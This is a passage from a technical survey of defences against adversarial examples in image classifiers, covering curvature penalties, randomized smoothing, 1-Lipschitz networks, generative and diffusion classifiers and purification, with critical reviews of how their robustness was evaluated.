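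Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, penalise the curvature instead. They had noticed that adversarial training makes the loss surface much flatter around the training images, and asked whether flatness alone would produce the robustness. Their method, known as CURE, compares the gradient at the image with the gradient a short step h away in a direction z:

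‖∇loss(x + hz) − ∇loss(x)‖²

This term is zero if the loss is linear between the two points. The direction z comes from the sign of the gradient, so x + hz is the image that a one-step attack would produce. CURE constructs this image but never trains the network to label it correctly, which makes the method a borderline case of clean-only training. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report robustness on par with adversarial training, but they did so two years before AutoAttack existed, so this claim has weaker support than the ImageNet result for the gradient penalty.

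Penalties act only at the training images, so a network can still be steep elsewhere. A proven upper limit on curvature is more useful because it yields a certified radius. Suppose the right class leads by 1 at an image, the slope of this lead is 0.5 there, and neither its slope nor its curvature exceeds 2 anywhere. The limit on slope, which is a Lipschitz bound, certifies a radius of 1/2, while the curvature bound certifies a radius of about 0.78, the value of r at which 0.5r + r² reaches 1. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) derives such curvature limits from the individual layers. If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the limit for the network is the sum of the layers' curvature limits. This again requires smooth activations, since the curvature at a ReLU kink is infinite.

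### Training on noisy images

Adding random noise to the training images also favours slow change, but only on average. Suppose the noise is normal with standard deviation σ in each pixel value. The first-order term averages to zero, because the noise is as likely to point along the gradient as against it. What remains is

average noisy loss ≈ loss(x) + (σ²/2) · (sum of the second derivatives over all pixel values)

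Each of the 3,072 input directions in CIFAR-10 contributes to this sum, so a few very steep ones hardly affect it, even though an attacker can put the whole perturbation into those few.

Training with noise helps against small perturbations. *Probabilistically robust conformal prediction* (2023) reports the accuracy of several networks under PGD with and without it. For a DenseNet-161 on CIFAR-10, noise of σ = 0.125 raised accuracy under attack from 23.28% to 73.15% and lowered clean accuracy from 95.42% to 88.17%. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, σ = 0.25 raised accuracy under attack from 19.56% to 56.15%. The attack must have been mild, because the ordinary networks still had between 20% and 55% accuracy under it on these two datasets, while such networks have practically no robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

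*PDA* (2019), a paper on data augmentation, reports instead that Gaussian noise adds little robustness on ImageNet as the images get larger. A possible reason, based on the linear classifier, is that the gap between worst-case and random perturbations grows with the number of pixels, so the noise used in training resembles the attack less.

It is also hard to train networks to classify noisy images. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on images with added noise of σ = 0.15. It correctly labelled 99.9% of the noisy training images but only 77.5% of the noisy test images.

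### The vote over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing turns accuracy under noise into a guarantee. It takes any base classifier and defines a new, smoothed classifier that returns the label the base classifier gives most often to noisy copies of the image. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the exact radius within which this vote cannot change. If the winning label has probability p > 1/2 under noise of standard deviation σ, the radius is

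σΦ⁻¹(p)

The proof looks for the worst possible base classifier:

1. A perturbation δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ.
2. Of all base classifiers that give the winning label with probability p before the shift, the one that loses most of it has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ.
3. For this classifier, the probability after the shift is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ).
4. It stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is below σΦ⁻¹(p).

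With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.326 and the radius is about 1.16. If the runner-up class has a known probability q, the radius is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), which is larger when q is below 1 − p.

The radius is a lower limit on the distance from the clean image to a change in the vote, whereas the same expression in the isoperimetric bound is an upper limit on the distance from a typical noisy copy to an error of the base classifier. The proof needs no assumption about the boundary's shape because it covers the worst case. No larger radius can be guaranteed without knowing more about the base classifier than p, because with the flat boundary in step 2 the vote changes at exactly that distance.

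The Lipschitz argument also applies to smoothing. If p is the winning label's probability under the noise, then Φ⁻¹(p) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, whatever the base classifier. The label keeps its majority until Φ⁻¹(p) falls to zero, which takes a distance of at least σ times its starting value.

### Estimating the vote

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

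1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common label as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how many get this label.
3. From the count, compute a value that p exceeds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If this value is above one half, return the label and the corresponding radius. Otherwise abstain.

Suppose σ = 0.5 and 99,000 of the 100,000 copies get the candidate label. The lower confidence limit on p is then 0.989 and the certified radius is about 1.145, slightly below the 1.16 it would be if p were known to be 0.99. If 99 out of 100 copies got the label instead, the limit would be 0.911 and the radius 0.67.

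The number of samples also caps the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, p could be as low as 0.99993, which certifies a radius of 3.81σ, or 0.95 for σ = 0.25 and 1.91 for σ = 0.5. A smaller radius needs far fewer copies. At σ = 0.25, a radius of 0.5 requires a p of only 0.977, and about 300 copies that all agree are enough to establish it.

The base classifier must work under heavy noise. At σ = 0.5, the noise added to a CIFAR-10 image has a typical length of 27.7, more than the average distance between two random points in the cube of possible images. An ordinarily trained network has never had such inputs in training and often mislabels them. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained the base classifier on images with noise of the same σ. Their results on ImageNet, in percent, are:

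| Radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Best σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67 | 49 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57 | 37 | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57 | 19 | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44 | 12 | 1.00 |

More noise allows larger radii but hides more of the image, so clean accuracy falls. Certifying one image took 110 seconds on ImageNet and 15 seconds on CIFAR-10. Predicting without a radius took only 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the classifier then abstained on 12% of ImageNet images at σ = 0.25.

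### Ready-made denoisers

The theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier, so the base classifier can consist of several parts. In 2020, Salman and colleagues proposed denoised smoothing, which puts a denoising network in front of an ordinary classifier and treats the pair as the base classifier. The ordinary classifier does not need retraining, because the images it receives look nearly clean.

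Carlini and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used an existing diffusion model as the denoiser. A diffusion model learns to recover images from mixtures √a · image + √(1 − a) · noise, for many values of a between 0 and 1. Multiplying a noisy copy with standard deviation σ by √a produces such a mixture when a = 1/(1 + σ²). These models use pixel values from −1 to 1, so noise of 0.5 on the usual 0-to-1 scale becomes σ = 1, which gives a = 1/2. The model then removes the noise in a single step.

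*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) describes the ImageNet version of this system, which uses an existing diffusion model for 256 × 256 images and a large pre-trained transformer with 88.6% clean accuracy. Carlini and colleagues certified 71% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5, compared with 49% for the noise-trained ResNet-50 of 2019. Nobody generated adversarial examples for either part, so this is a clean-only result. The 2025 paper also reports that longer denoising adds variance through its extra random steps, which lowers clean accuracy.

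Training a base classifier for smoothing can work better than using a pre-trained diffusion model as a denoiser. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) compares several methods on MNIST at σ = 0.25. At a radius of 0.75, smoothing with plain noise training certified 69.0% of the digits, a trained denoiser 85.4% and a pre-trained diffusion model 90.2%. A base classifier trained to give consistent answers across noisy copies of each digit reached 96.0%. A denoised digit differs slightly from a real one, so a classifier trained only on real digits may misclassify it.

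In all these systems the guarantee comes from the noise and the vote. A diffusion model that cleans the input once, without a vote, has no certified radius.

### Networks that cannot stretch a perturbation

A network made of layers with Lipschitz constant 1 is itself 1-Lipschitz, so a single evaluation gives both the label and a certified radius. ReLU already has constant 1, so only the weights need to be constrained. A weight matrix with constant 1 may still shrink most vectors, and after many layers little of the image's content would remain. Designers therefore prefer orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length.

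Brau and colleagues describe several ways to obtain orthogonal weight matrices. A penalty on ‖WᵀW − I‖² makes each weight matrix W nearly orthogonal, so its Lipschitz constant is only approximately 1. Another method trains an unrestricted matrix θ and uses exp(θ − θᵀ) as the weight matrix, which is orthogonal for every θ. A third updates W directly, with each training step going from one orthogonal matrix to another.

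Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, take the last route. At each training step they multiply the matrix by a small rotation, which they approximate with a few terms of a series, and once per epoch they restore exact orthogonality. They also prove that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if its filter has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter shifts the picture, and flips its sign if the entry is −1. Their network therefore replaces convolutions by shifting some channels one position and mixing the channels with orthogonal matrices.

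A 1-Lipschitz network still has to score the true class well above the others. During training, the usual loss subtracts about √2 · ε from the true class's score, so that the gap has to be large enough to certify a radius of ε. This accounts for the worst case without perturbing any image. The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent, as reported by Hu and colleagues. AOL and BRONet are earlier 1-Lipschitz networks, and the last two rows add images from a diffusion model to the training set.

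| Network | Clean | Radius 0.14 | Radius 0.28 | Radius 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL Large | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| BRONet | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt, 256 million weights | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| BRONet, generated images | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt, 512 million weights, generated images | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

Replacing BRONet with a LipNeXt more than seven times its size added 5.5 points of clean accuracy but only 1.3 points at the largest radius. Adding training data helped more than enlarging the model. Brau and colleagues cite a finding that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy, so each further gain of that size requires twice as much additional data as the one before.

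On ImageNet, a LipNeXt with two billion weights has 41.0% clean accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy at radius 1. The certified accuracy is about eight points higher than that of the previous 1-Lipschitz network, but well below the 37% that randomized smoothing reached in 2019 with an ordinary ResNet-50. The 1-Lipschitz network is faster than randomized smoothing, and its guarantee doesn't depend on sampling.

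### How far a certificate reaches

A proof covers every perturbation within the radius, including those no known attack would find. Because the proof doesn't use the outcome of an attack, gradient masking is irrelevant and stronger future attacks cannot lower certified accuracy.

The computation behind these guarantees can fail. At the usual confidence level, sampling gives a wrong radius for at most 0.1% of images on average. An attacker can also choose a perturbation within the radius that brings the vote close to a tie, so a classifier that uses few noisy copies often abstains. For 1-Lipschitz networks, underestimating L makes the certified radius too large. A common algorithm approaches the true value from below, and stopping it at 90% of that value inflates every radius by 11%. Brau and colleagues describe a case in which the software certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at radius 1.58,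 although some of those images had adversarial examples within that radius. LipNeXt trains in 16-bit arithmetic, so its guarantee also depends on how closely the stored matrices match the exact ones.

The main limitation is that the certificates bound the ℓ2 norm, while the usual threat model bounds the ℓ∞ norm. An ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 can have an ℓ2 length of 1.74, so a certificate needs at least that radius to cover it. The largest radius in the table above, 0.42, covers ℓ∞ perturbations of only about 2/255. With smoothing at σ = 0.5, a radius of 1.74 requires 99.975% of the noisy copies to agree. With σ = 1 the requirement drops to 96%, but the noise then obscures most of the picture. On ImageNet, an ℓ∞ perturbation of 4/255 can have an ℓ2 length of 6.1, twice the largest radius at which Cohen and colleagues report certified accuracy.

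Certifying this much ℓ2 distance also requires more robustness than necessary if the attacker is limited in the ℓ∞ norm. A perturbation of length 1.74 could change three colour values from 0 to 1 and leave the rest alone. An ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 forbids such changes, but the classifier still has to resist them because the proof covers the whole ℓ2 ball. A certified network may well be robust at 8/255 on many images where the proof doesn't cover that limit, but the evidence for this is again that an attack failed.

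### Denoising inside the network

Filtering noise does not by itself guarantee robustness. In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) observed that a small perturbation of the pixels produces strong, noise-like activity in the hidden layers of an ImageNet network. They inserted four blocks that filter this activity. For each position, the best version of the block takes a weighted average of the features at all positions, passes the result through a small convolution and adds it to the original features.

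All of Xie and colleagues' robustness results come from adversarially trained networks. Under a 2,000-step targeted attack at about ε = 16/255, the blocks raised a ResNet-152's accuracy from 39.2% to 42.6%. They also trained the same designs on clean images only, but tested those networks only on clean images, where every variant's accuracy was within 0.2 points of the plain network's 78.91%. Their experiments therefore give no evidence that the blocks make a clean-trained network more robust.

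The Lipschitz argument gives no reason to expect it either. Averaging cancels random noise, which differs from one position to the next, but an attacker can compute gradients through the filter and choose a perturbation whose effects add up. A plain averaging filter cannot lengthen a perturbation, but the block adds the filter's output to the unfiltered features, so the block's Lipschitz constant can be as high as 1 + c, where c is the constant of the convolution. With c = 1, four blocks can multiply the bound for the whole network by 16. The best version is equivalent to the attention layers of a transformer, which Brau and colleagues say have no finite Lipschitz constant.

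## Generative classifiers and purification under attack

A generative model learns what images look like, whereas an ordinary classifier learns only which label goes with an image. Defences can use this knowledge in two ways. A generative classifier picks the class under which the image is most likely. Purification uses a generative model to make the image more like natural images, then passes the result to an ordinary classifier. Neither method needs adversarial examples in training.

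### Classification by Bayes' rule

A generative classifier learns p(x | y), the probability density of an image x within class y, and obtains the class probabilities from Bayes' rule:

p(y | x) = p(x | y) p(y) / Σₖ p(x | k) p(k)

If all classes are equally common, it picks the class with the highest p(x | y).

*Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* (Li, Bradshaw and Sharma, 2019) explains why generative classifiers should be more robust. Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of a cat until the classifier labels it "dog", though it still clearly shows a cat. A perfect generative model would assign this image a far lower p(x | dog) than it assigns real dogs. The classifier should therefore not label it "dog", and if it does, a detector could reject the image because its likelihood is too low. An ordinary network has no comparable check, since softmax compares the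 classes only with one another.

The argument assumes that adversarial examples lie away from the natural images of the class they imitate, and that the model assigns these adversarial examples a low density. The first assumption can fail even for a perfect model. The Bayes-optimal classifier for Richardson and Weiss's asymmetric synthetic faces used the true densities and was still vulnerable to adversarial examples. The second assumption fails because of how generative models learn.

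### How little the class matters to the likelihood

Most generative models train by maximum likelihood. For an image x with label y, the quantity to minimize splits into two parts:

−log p(x, y) = −log p(x) − log p(y | x)

The first part is the number of bits needed to describe the image, and the second is the number needed to describe its label. *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2019) points out that the first is far larger. The paper's models need about 3.5 bits per colour value on CIFAR-10, or roughly 10,800 bits per image. A model that guesses evenly among the ten classes needs only log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, for the label. Ignoring the class altogether therefore adds only 0.03% to the total.

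They tested this with a flow model, an invertible network that turns images into random numbers with a simple distribution, so the likelihood can be calculated exactly. Trained for likelihood alone, it classified only 56.8% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Adding a classification loss raised the accuracy to 83.2%, and a version that reserves part of the representation for the class reached 84.0%. Both had slightly worse likelihoods than the first model.

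The same imbalance undermines the detector. For a ten-class model to be 99.999% sure of its answer, the right class needs to lead every other by only about 20 bits. The likelihoods of real photographs differ by far more than that, so a photograph paired with the wrong label doesn't stand out. Fetaya and colleagues found that the likelihoods of test images under the right class and under the best wrong class overlapped almost completely. Likelihood is also a poor guide to what people find natural. Bauer and Bindschaedler (2021), in *Generative Models for Security*, note that even the background colour can change it substantially, and that a low-likelihood image may look more realistic than a high-likelihood one.

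### A nearly perfect model that is easy to fool

A better model would not necessarily solve the problem. Fetaya and colleagues construct a counterexample in which the model is almost exactly right, but an attacker can still fool it on nearly half of the data.

In d dimensions, class 0 lies almost entirely in a thin shell between radius 1 and radius 1 + Δ, with a small share λ₁ spread evenly over the ball inside the shell. Class 1 lies almost entirely between radius 2 and radius 3, with an even smaller share λ₂ inside the same ball. The model describes class 1 perfectly but simplifies class 0 by spreading it evenly over the shell and the ball together.

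With numbers of CIFAR-10 size, let d = 3,072, Δ = 0.01, λ₁ = 0.001 and λ₂ = 0.000001:

1. In truth, a point inside the ball belongs to class 0 with odds of 1,000 to 1.
2. The ball makes up 1.01⁻³⁰⁷² of the combined volume of ball and shell, about 5 parts in 10¹⁴. The model therefore puts practically none of class 0 inside the ball.
3. Inside the ball, the model favours class 1 by about 19 million to 1.
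4. Almost all points of class 0 lie in the shell, where the model classifies them correctly. An attacker needs to move them inwards by at most 0.01 to change the answer.
5. The move raises the likelihood of the point about 19 million times, so a detector that rejects unlikely inputs will accept it.

The usual measure of the difference between two distributions is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio of their densities. Here it is about 0.011 in one direction and 0.0005 in the other, so the model would score as excellent on standard measures of fit. The example proves that a good likelihood alone cannot guarantee robustness, because a region with almost no probability can lie right next to most of the data. It doesn't prove that models of photographs have this flaw.

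### Flow models on digits and photographs

Fetaya and colleagues then attacked their flow models, combined with a detector that rejects low-likelihood images, in two ways. The Carlini–Wagner attack follows gradients to find the smallest perturbation that works. The boundary attack uses only the classifier's decisions. It starts from a real image of another class and moves step by step towards the image under attack while remaining misclassified. The table gives the share of attacks that produced images that were misclassified and passed the detector, within an ℓ2 distance of 1.5 on MNIST and 0.13 on CIFAR-10. Each range covers two models.

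| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, ignoring the detector | 0–1% | 0% |
| Carlini–Wagner, also targeting the detector | 14–17% | 3–6% |
| Boundary, ignoring the detector | 36–43% | 67–72% |
| Boundary, also targeting the detector | 0% | 100% |

On CIFAR-10, the second boundary attack succeeded every time, at about a quarter of the usual ℓ2 radius, even though the detector was strict enough to reject 21.4% of genuine test images. An evaluation using only gradient attacks would have measured the same models' robust accuracy at over 90% on the images they classify correctly.

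MNIST gives the opposite result because images between its classes have low likelihood. When Fetaya and colleagues blended two digits of different classes, the likelihood fell sharply in the middle, and only 0.5% of 1,487 pairs had a path on which the detector accepted every blend. For photographs, the detector accepted every blend of all 1,179 pairs, and the blends were on average slightly more likely than the photographs. On photographs, the boundary attack can therefore move from one class to another using only images that the detector accepts.

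To test whether the difficulty comes from classifying photographs or from modelling them, they pasted MNIST digits onto CIFAR-10 backgrounds. Classification remained easy, with 98% accuracy, but the model again assigned blends of two images as high a likelihood as real ones. Most of the likelihood now came from the background. Success on plain MNIST, where the class determines most of the pixels, is therefore weak evidence for generative classifiers in general.

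### The deep Bayes classifier, tested twice

Li and colleagues built their classifiers from variational autoencoders, which encode an image as a random latent vector instead of a fixed one. For each class, the classifier draws ten of these vectors and scores the class by how well they fit the image and the label. GBZ was the most robust design. All the designs classified over 98% of clean MNIST images correctly.

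On MNIST at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, GBZ kept 29.7% accuracy under PGD, and the other generative designs kept 2% to 7%. On a dataset of only planes and frogs from CIFAR-10, at a radius of 0.05 (about 13/255), GBZ kept 83.9% and the others about 67%. On full CIFAR-10, the purely generative designs Li and colleagues report had a clean accuracy below 50%, so they ran the generative classifier on features from VGG16, an ordinary pre-trained network, and reported much better robustness than VGG16 alone.

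Li and colleagues also checked for gradient masking and concluded that it was unlikely, because transfer attacks and a black-box attack were less effective than white-box PGD, as expected when gradients are informative. They said they were not claiming robustness to all possible attacks.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-tested this classifier and twelve other defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). They doubted the original evaluation because its attacks could not reduce accuracy to zero on MNIST even at a radius of 0.5. At that radius, an attacker can turn every digit into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guess.

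Trying thousands of random perturbations reduced MNIST accuracy below 50% because the classifier's output was random. Given the same clean digit repeatedly, the classifier misclassified it 5% to 10% of the time. If each prediction has a 10% chance of being wrong, seven attempts on an unperturbed image will produce at least one error more than half the time.

Tramèr and colleagues looked for a reliable way to generate adversarial examples by examining the four terms that make up each class score: the error in reconstructing the image, the error in predicting the label, and two terms for the latent vector. Only the label term differed much between classes, so they ran PGD on that term alone, averaging over 100 latent vectors instead of ten. Accuracy fell below 5% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, at perturbation sizes of 0.3 and 8/255 respectively.

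This agrees well with the bit-counting argument. The reconstruction was supposed to expose unnatural images, but it hardly influenced the choice of class. Although the classifier was generative in design, it chose classes mostly through a learned mapping from latent vectors to labels. The checks for gradient masking had compared several attacks on the same noisy total score, all of them weak.

The detector didn't help either. On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and colleagues changed each image until its VGG16 features matched those of an image from another class. This fooled both the classifier and the detector every time. On MNIST, the attack on both had a 90% chance of success over the classifier's random draws, and 100% once they fixed the draws. They did not test the purely generative classifiers for planes and frogs, so the original figures for those are still based on the attacks by Li and colleagues.

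### Analysis by synthesis on MNIST

In 2018, Schott and colleagues proposed a related classifier called analysis by synthesis. It also uses variational autoencoders, but searches much harder for the best explanation of an image under each class. According to Li and colleagues, it tries thousands of random latent vectors for every pair of image and class, then improves the result over tens of optimization steps. This estimates each p(x | y) more closely but makes classification very slow.

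Fetaya and colleagues regard this model as proof that generative classifiers can be very robust in practice, but only on MNIST. Their results show why one should not extend this conclusion to photographs. Tramèr and colleagues leave it to readers to test whether their attacks also work on this model.

### Energy-based classifiers

A softmax classifier has one unused degree of freedom. Logits of 5 and 2 give the same class probabilities as logits of 105 and 102, because only their difference matters. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019) introduced the joint energy-based model, or JEM, which uses this freedom to represent how likely the image is. With logits z_y(x) and an unknown constant Z,

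p(x, y) = exp(z_y(x)) / Z and p(x) = Σ_y exp(z_y(x)) / Z

The class probabilities p(y | x) are still the usual softmax. The energy of an image is −log Σ_y exp(z_y(x)), so more probable images have lower energy.

Training maximizes log p(y | x) + log p(x). The first term is the ordinary classification objective. The second term is impossible to compute because of the constant Z, but its gradient can be estimated using only samples from the model. Training lowers the energy of real images and raises the energy of the samples. Sampling starts from random noise or an earlier sample and takes noisy gradient steps towards lower energy.

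Yang, Ye and colleagues (2021) note in *Generative Max-Mahalanobis Classifiers for Image Classification, Generation and More* that JEM training resembles adversarial training in that both follow gradients with respect to the pixels and then train on the result. But a JEM sample does not start from a correctly classified image and is not meant to cause an error, so JEM counts as clean-only training.

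The gain in robustness is small. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Yang and colleagues measured 21.23% accuracy under 40 steps of PGD, compared with 4.95% for an ordinary network of the same design. The version that Croce and Hein tested had only 6.36% accuracy under AutoAttack. *JEM++* (2021), a faster and more stable variant, is about as robust as JEM under PGD and less robust than adversarially trained networks.

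*Towards Bridging the Performance Gaps of Joint Energy-based Models* (2022) links the gain in robustness to a smooth energy function around real images, which results from raising the energy of the samples. More sampling steps produce samples closer to real images, and raising the energy of these samples makes the energy function sharper around the real ones. A better sampler may therefore reduce robustness, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that robustness comes from an accurate model of the data.

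When the network is confident, a smooth energy also limits mainly how fast the top logit changes, because the energy's slope is almost entirely that logit's slope. The margin depends on the difference between the top logit and its closest rival, and the rival's slope barely affects the energy until the rival has a substantial probability. An attacker can therefore exploit a steep rival logit even where the energy is smooth.

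### Fixed class centres

Yang and colleagues replaced JEM's softmax layer with a Max-Mahalanobis classifier, which gives each class a fixed centre in feature space and places the centres as far apart as possible. If φ(x) is the network's feature vector for an image x and μ_y is the centre of class y, the energy of the pair (x, y) is proportional to ‖φ(x) − μ_y‖², and the classifier picks the class with the closest centre. The table shows accuracies in percent on CIFAR-10 under 40 steps of PGD.

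| Network | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 93.56 | 19.05 | 4.95 | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| JEM | 92.83 | 34.39 | 21.23 | 5.82 | 0.50 |
| Fixed centres, ordinary training | 94.34 | 44.83 | 42.22 | 41.76 | 38.69 |
| Fixed centres, generative training | 94.13 | 56.29 | 56.27 | 56.13 | 55.02 |

The last row is not believable as a measurement of robustness. Making the radius eight times larger lets the attacker change every value by up to an eighth of its full range, yet the attacker gains only 1.3 percentage points. PGD finds almost no errors beyond those it finds within 4/255, which is what vanishing gradients would produce.

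The Carlini–Wagner attack, which has no fixed radius, fooled the same network on almost every image. Its perturbations had an average ℓ2 length of 1.69 without a target class and 1.55 with one, compared with 0.21 and 0.33 for the softmax network. An untargeted attack should never need a longer perturbation than a targeted one, because it can end in any wrong class, and it didn't need one on the three other networks. The untargeted attack ran for only a tenth as many iterations, so it had probably not converged, and the true distances may be much shorter than either figure.

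Tramèr and colleagues had already broken the ordinary version, which Pang and colleagues proposed as a defence in 2020, with the same training objective as the third row of the table. In the network that Tramèr and colleagues examined, the largest logit was near 0 and all others were near −200, a gap well past the point at which the cross-entropy gradient becomes zero in 32-bit arithmetic. Dividing the logits by a constant lowered the accuracy only from 24% to 18%. Tramèr and colleagues then dropped cross-entropy and used gradient descent to move φ(x) directly to each wrong centre. At a radius of 0.031, this reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to less than 0.5%.

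The same attack applies unchanged to the generatively trained version, because the two versions use the same decision rule. Yang and colleagues report results only for the PGD and Carlini–Wagner attacks. Until someone also runs the attack described above, the 56% is weak evidence that generative training added any robustness.

### Diffusion classifiers

Diffusion models represent photographs much better than the generative models of 2018 and 2019. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, turn one into a classifier. Their diffusion model takes a noisy image, a noise level t and a class y, and predicts the noise ε in the image. It does this best when y is the true class. To classify an image x:

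1. For each noise level t, mix the image with random noise: x_t = √α_t · x + σ_t · ε.
2. For each class y, let the model predict the noise and compute the squared error ‖ε_θ(x_t, t, y) − ε‖².
3. Average the errors over all noise levels, with weights w_t.
4. Pick the class with the smallest average error.

The rule approximates Bayes' rule, because the negative of the weighted average error is, up to a small constant, a lower bound on log p(x | y). A standard diffusion model needs one evaluation for every combination of class and noise level. Chen and colleagues changed its last layer to predict the noise for all classes at once. Using fewer noise levels barely affected clean accuracy but greatly reduced robust accuracy.

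Chen and colleagues also derive what a perfect diffusion model would do. It would compare x with a weighted average of the stored images of each class and favour the class whose images are closest, much like a nearest-neighbour classifier. This ideal classifier had a robust accuracy of 100% under AutoAttack, which they take as support for their approach. But the stored images included the test images. An image altered by 8/255 is at most 1.74 away from its original, which is stored with the correct label. The result was therefore almost guaranteed, and it doesn't show how well the classifier would handle new photographs, for which comparing pixels is a poor method.

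The trained model is a fairer test. Chen and colleagues also tried moving each image towards higher likelihood before classifying it. This method, called likelihood maximization, uses the diffusion model without class labels and takes five gradient steps, changing no pixel value by more than 8/255. The table shows their results, in percent, on 512 CIFAR-10 test images.

| Classifier | Clean | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 0.5 | Spatial attack |
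|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBGC, an earlier classifier based on a related generative model | 95.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| JEM | 92.90 | 8.20 | 26.37 | 0.05 |
| Diffusion classifier | 93.55 | 35.94 | 76.95 | 93.55 |
| Likelihood maximization, then an ordinary network | 87.89 | 71.68 | 75.00 | 87.50 |
| Likelihood maximization, then the diffusion classifier | 89.85 | 75.67 | 82.03 | 89.45 |
| Adversarial training in ℓ∞, with generated images | 93.36 | 70.90 | 69.73 | 2.93 |

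Generative modelling alone does not make a classifier robust. SBGC, in the first row, also applies Bayes' rule and has the highest clean accuracy in the table, but it has no robustness.

The 35.94% for the plain diffusion classifier is the most credible of the high figures. AutoAttack can attack this classifier directly, and the classifier's gradients barely depend on the random draw, with a cosine similarity of about 98% between two gradients computed with different draws. The model never saw an adversarial example, yet it appears to resist about a third of these attacks, while an ordinary network has practically zero robust accuracy at this radius.

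### How firm is the 75.67%?

Likelihood maximization accounts for most of the higher figure, since it brings even an ordinary network to 71.68%. It is also the hardest part to attack. Purification follows the gradient of the diffusion loss, so the attacker's gradient requires second derivatives of that loss, which take too much memory for five steps. Chen and colleagues therefore used backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), in which the attacker runs the full defence but computes the gradient as if the purification step returned its input unchanged.

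They checked BPDA against the exact gradient using a single purification step. The attack with the exact gradient left 69.53% of images correctly classified and the attack with BPDA left 69.92%, a difference of two images. With five steps, BPDA left 75.67%. BPDA ignores more of the computation as the number of steps grows, so the one-step check doesn't rule out a weaker attack as the cause of the 5.75-point gain.

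A second adaptive attack was designed to produce adversarial examples that already have a high likelihood, so that purification would leave them unchanged. It used three versions of the loss, one of them without the likelihood term, and counted an image as broken if any version worked. Accuracy was 77.54%, higher than under BPDA alone. Adding losses to an attack cannot weaken it if everything else stays the same, so this attack must have run with weaker settings or been affected by random variation, and the higher accuracy is little evidence of robustness.

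The spatial attack, which shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their values, did not change any of the plain diffusion classifier's correct answers. An attack with no effect usually has a technical problem. Chen and colleagues base their claim of broad robustness, more than 30 points above earlier methods on average, largely on the results for this attack. They also tested only 512 images, so the 75.67% figure has a margin of error of about 3.7 points, while its lead over adversarial training is 4.8 points.

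*Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024), a follow-up to this work, addresses some of these doubts by proving that a diffusion classifier's output can change only at a limited rate as the image changes. For the original classifier, this limit is the same everywhere and gives small certified radii. The paper therefore adapts the classifier to images with added Gaussian noise, which allows a tighter bound that depends on the image. With one existing diffusion model and no extra data, this version is certified robust on over 80% of CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.25 and over 70% at 0.5.

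These values are high. The best 1-Lipschitz network above, which had generated images added to its training data, certified 55.8% at a radius of 0.42. The values confirm that diffusion classifiers can have substantial robustness to small ℓ2 perturbations, but they don't confirm the 75.67%, because an ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255 can have an ℓ2 norm more than three times the largest of these radii, and the certified classifier doesn't include likelihood maximization.

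### Purification

Purification modifies the input before an ordinary classifier labels it. Two early versions date from 2018. Defense-GAN uses a generative adversarial network, which turns random latent vectors into realistic images, and replaces the input with the closest image the network can generate. PixelDefend uses PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from the previous ones, and adjusts the input's pixels within a small range to make the image more likely. Fawzi and colleagues' theorem on projecting inputs onto a generator's images gives purification some support, but only if the projection is exact and the classifier is already stable on generated images.

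Li and colleagues point out that the whole approach is vulnerable because the generative model and the classifier learn separately and may rely on different features. The classifier can therefore misclassify an image that the generative model scores as natural. Chen and colleagues add that most purification defences mask gradients and fail under adaptive attacks.

DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues proposed in 2022, uses a diffusion model:

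1. Choose a time t* between 0 and 1, where 0 is the clean image and 1 is pure noise. For CIFAR-10, t* is about 0.1.
2. Add the amount of Gaussian noise that belongs to t*. The noise is meant to drown out the adversarial perturbation while leaving the content of the picture recognizable.
3. Run the diffusion model's reverse process from t* back to 0, removing the noise in many small steps.
4. Classify the result with an ordinary network.

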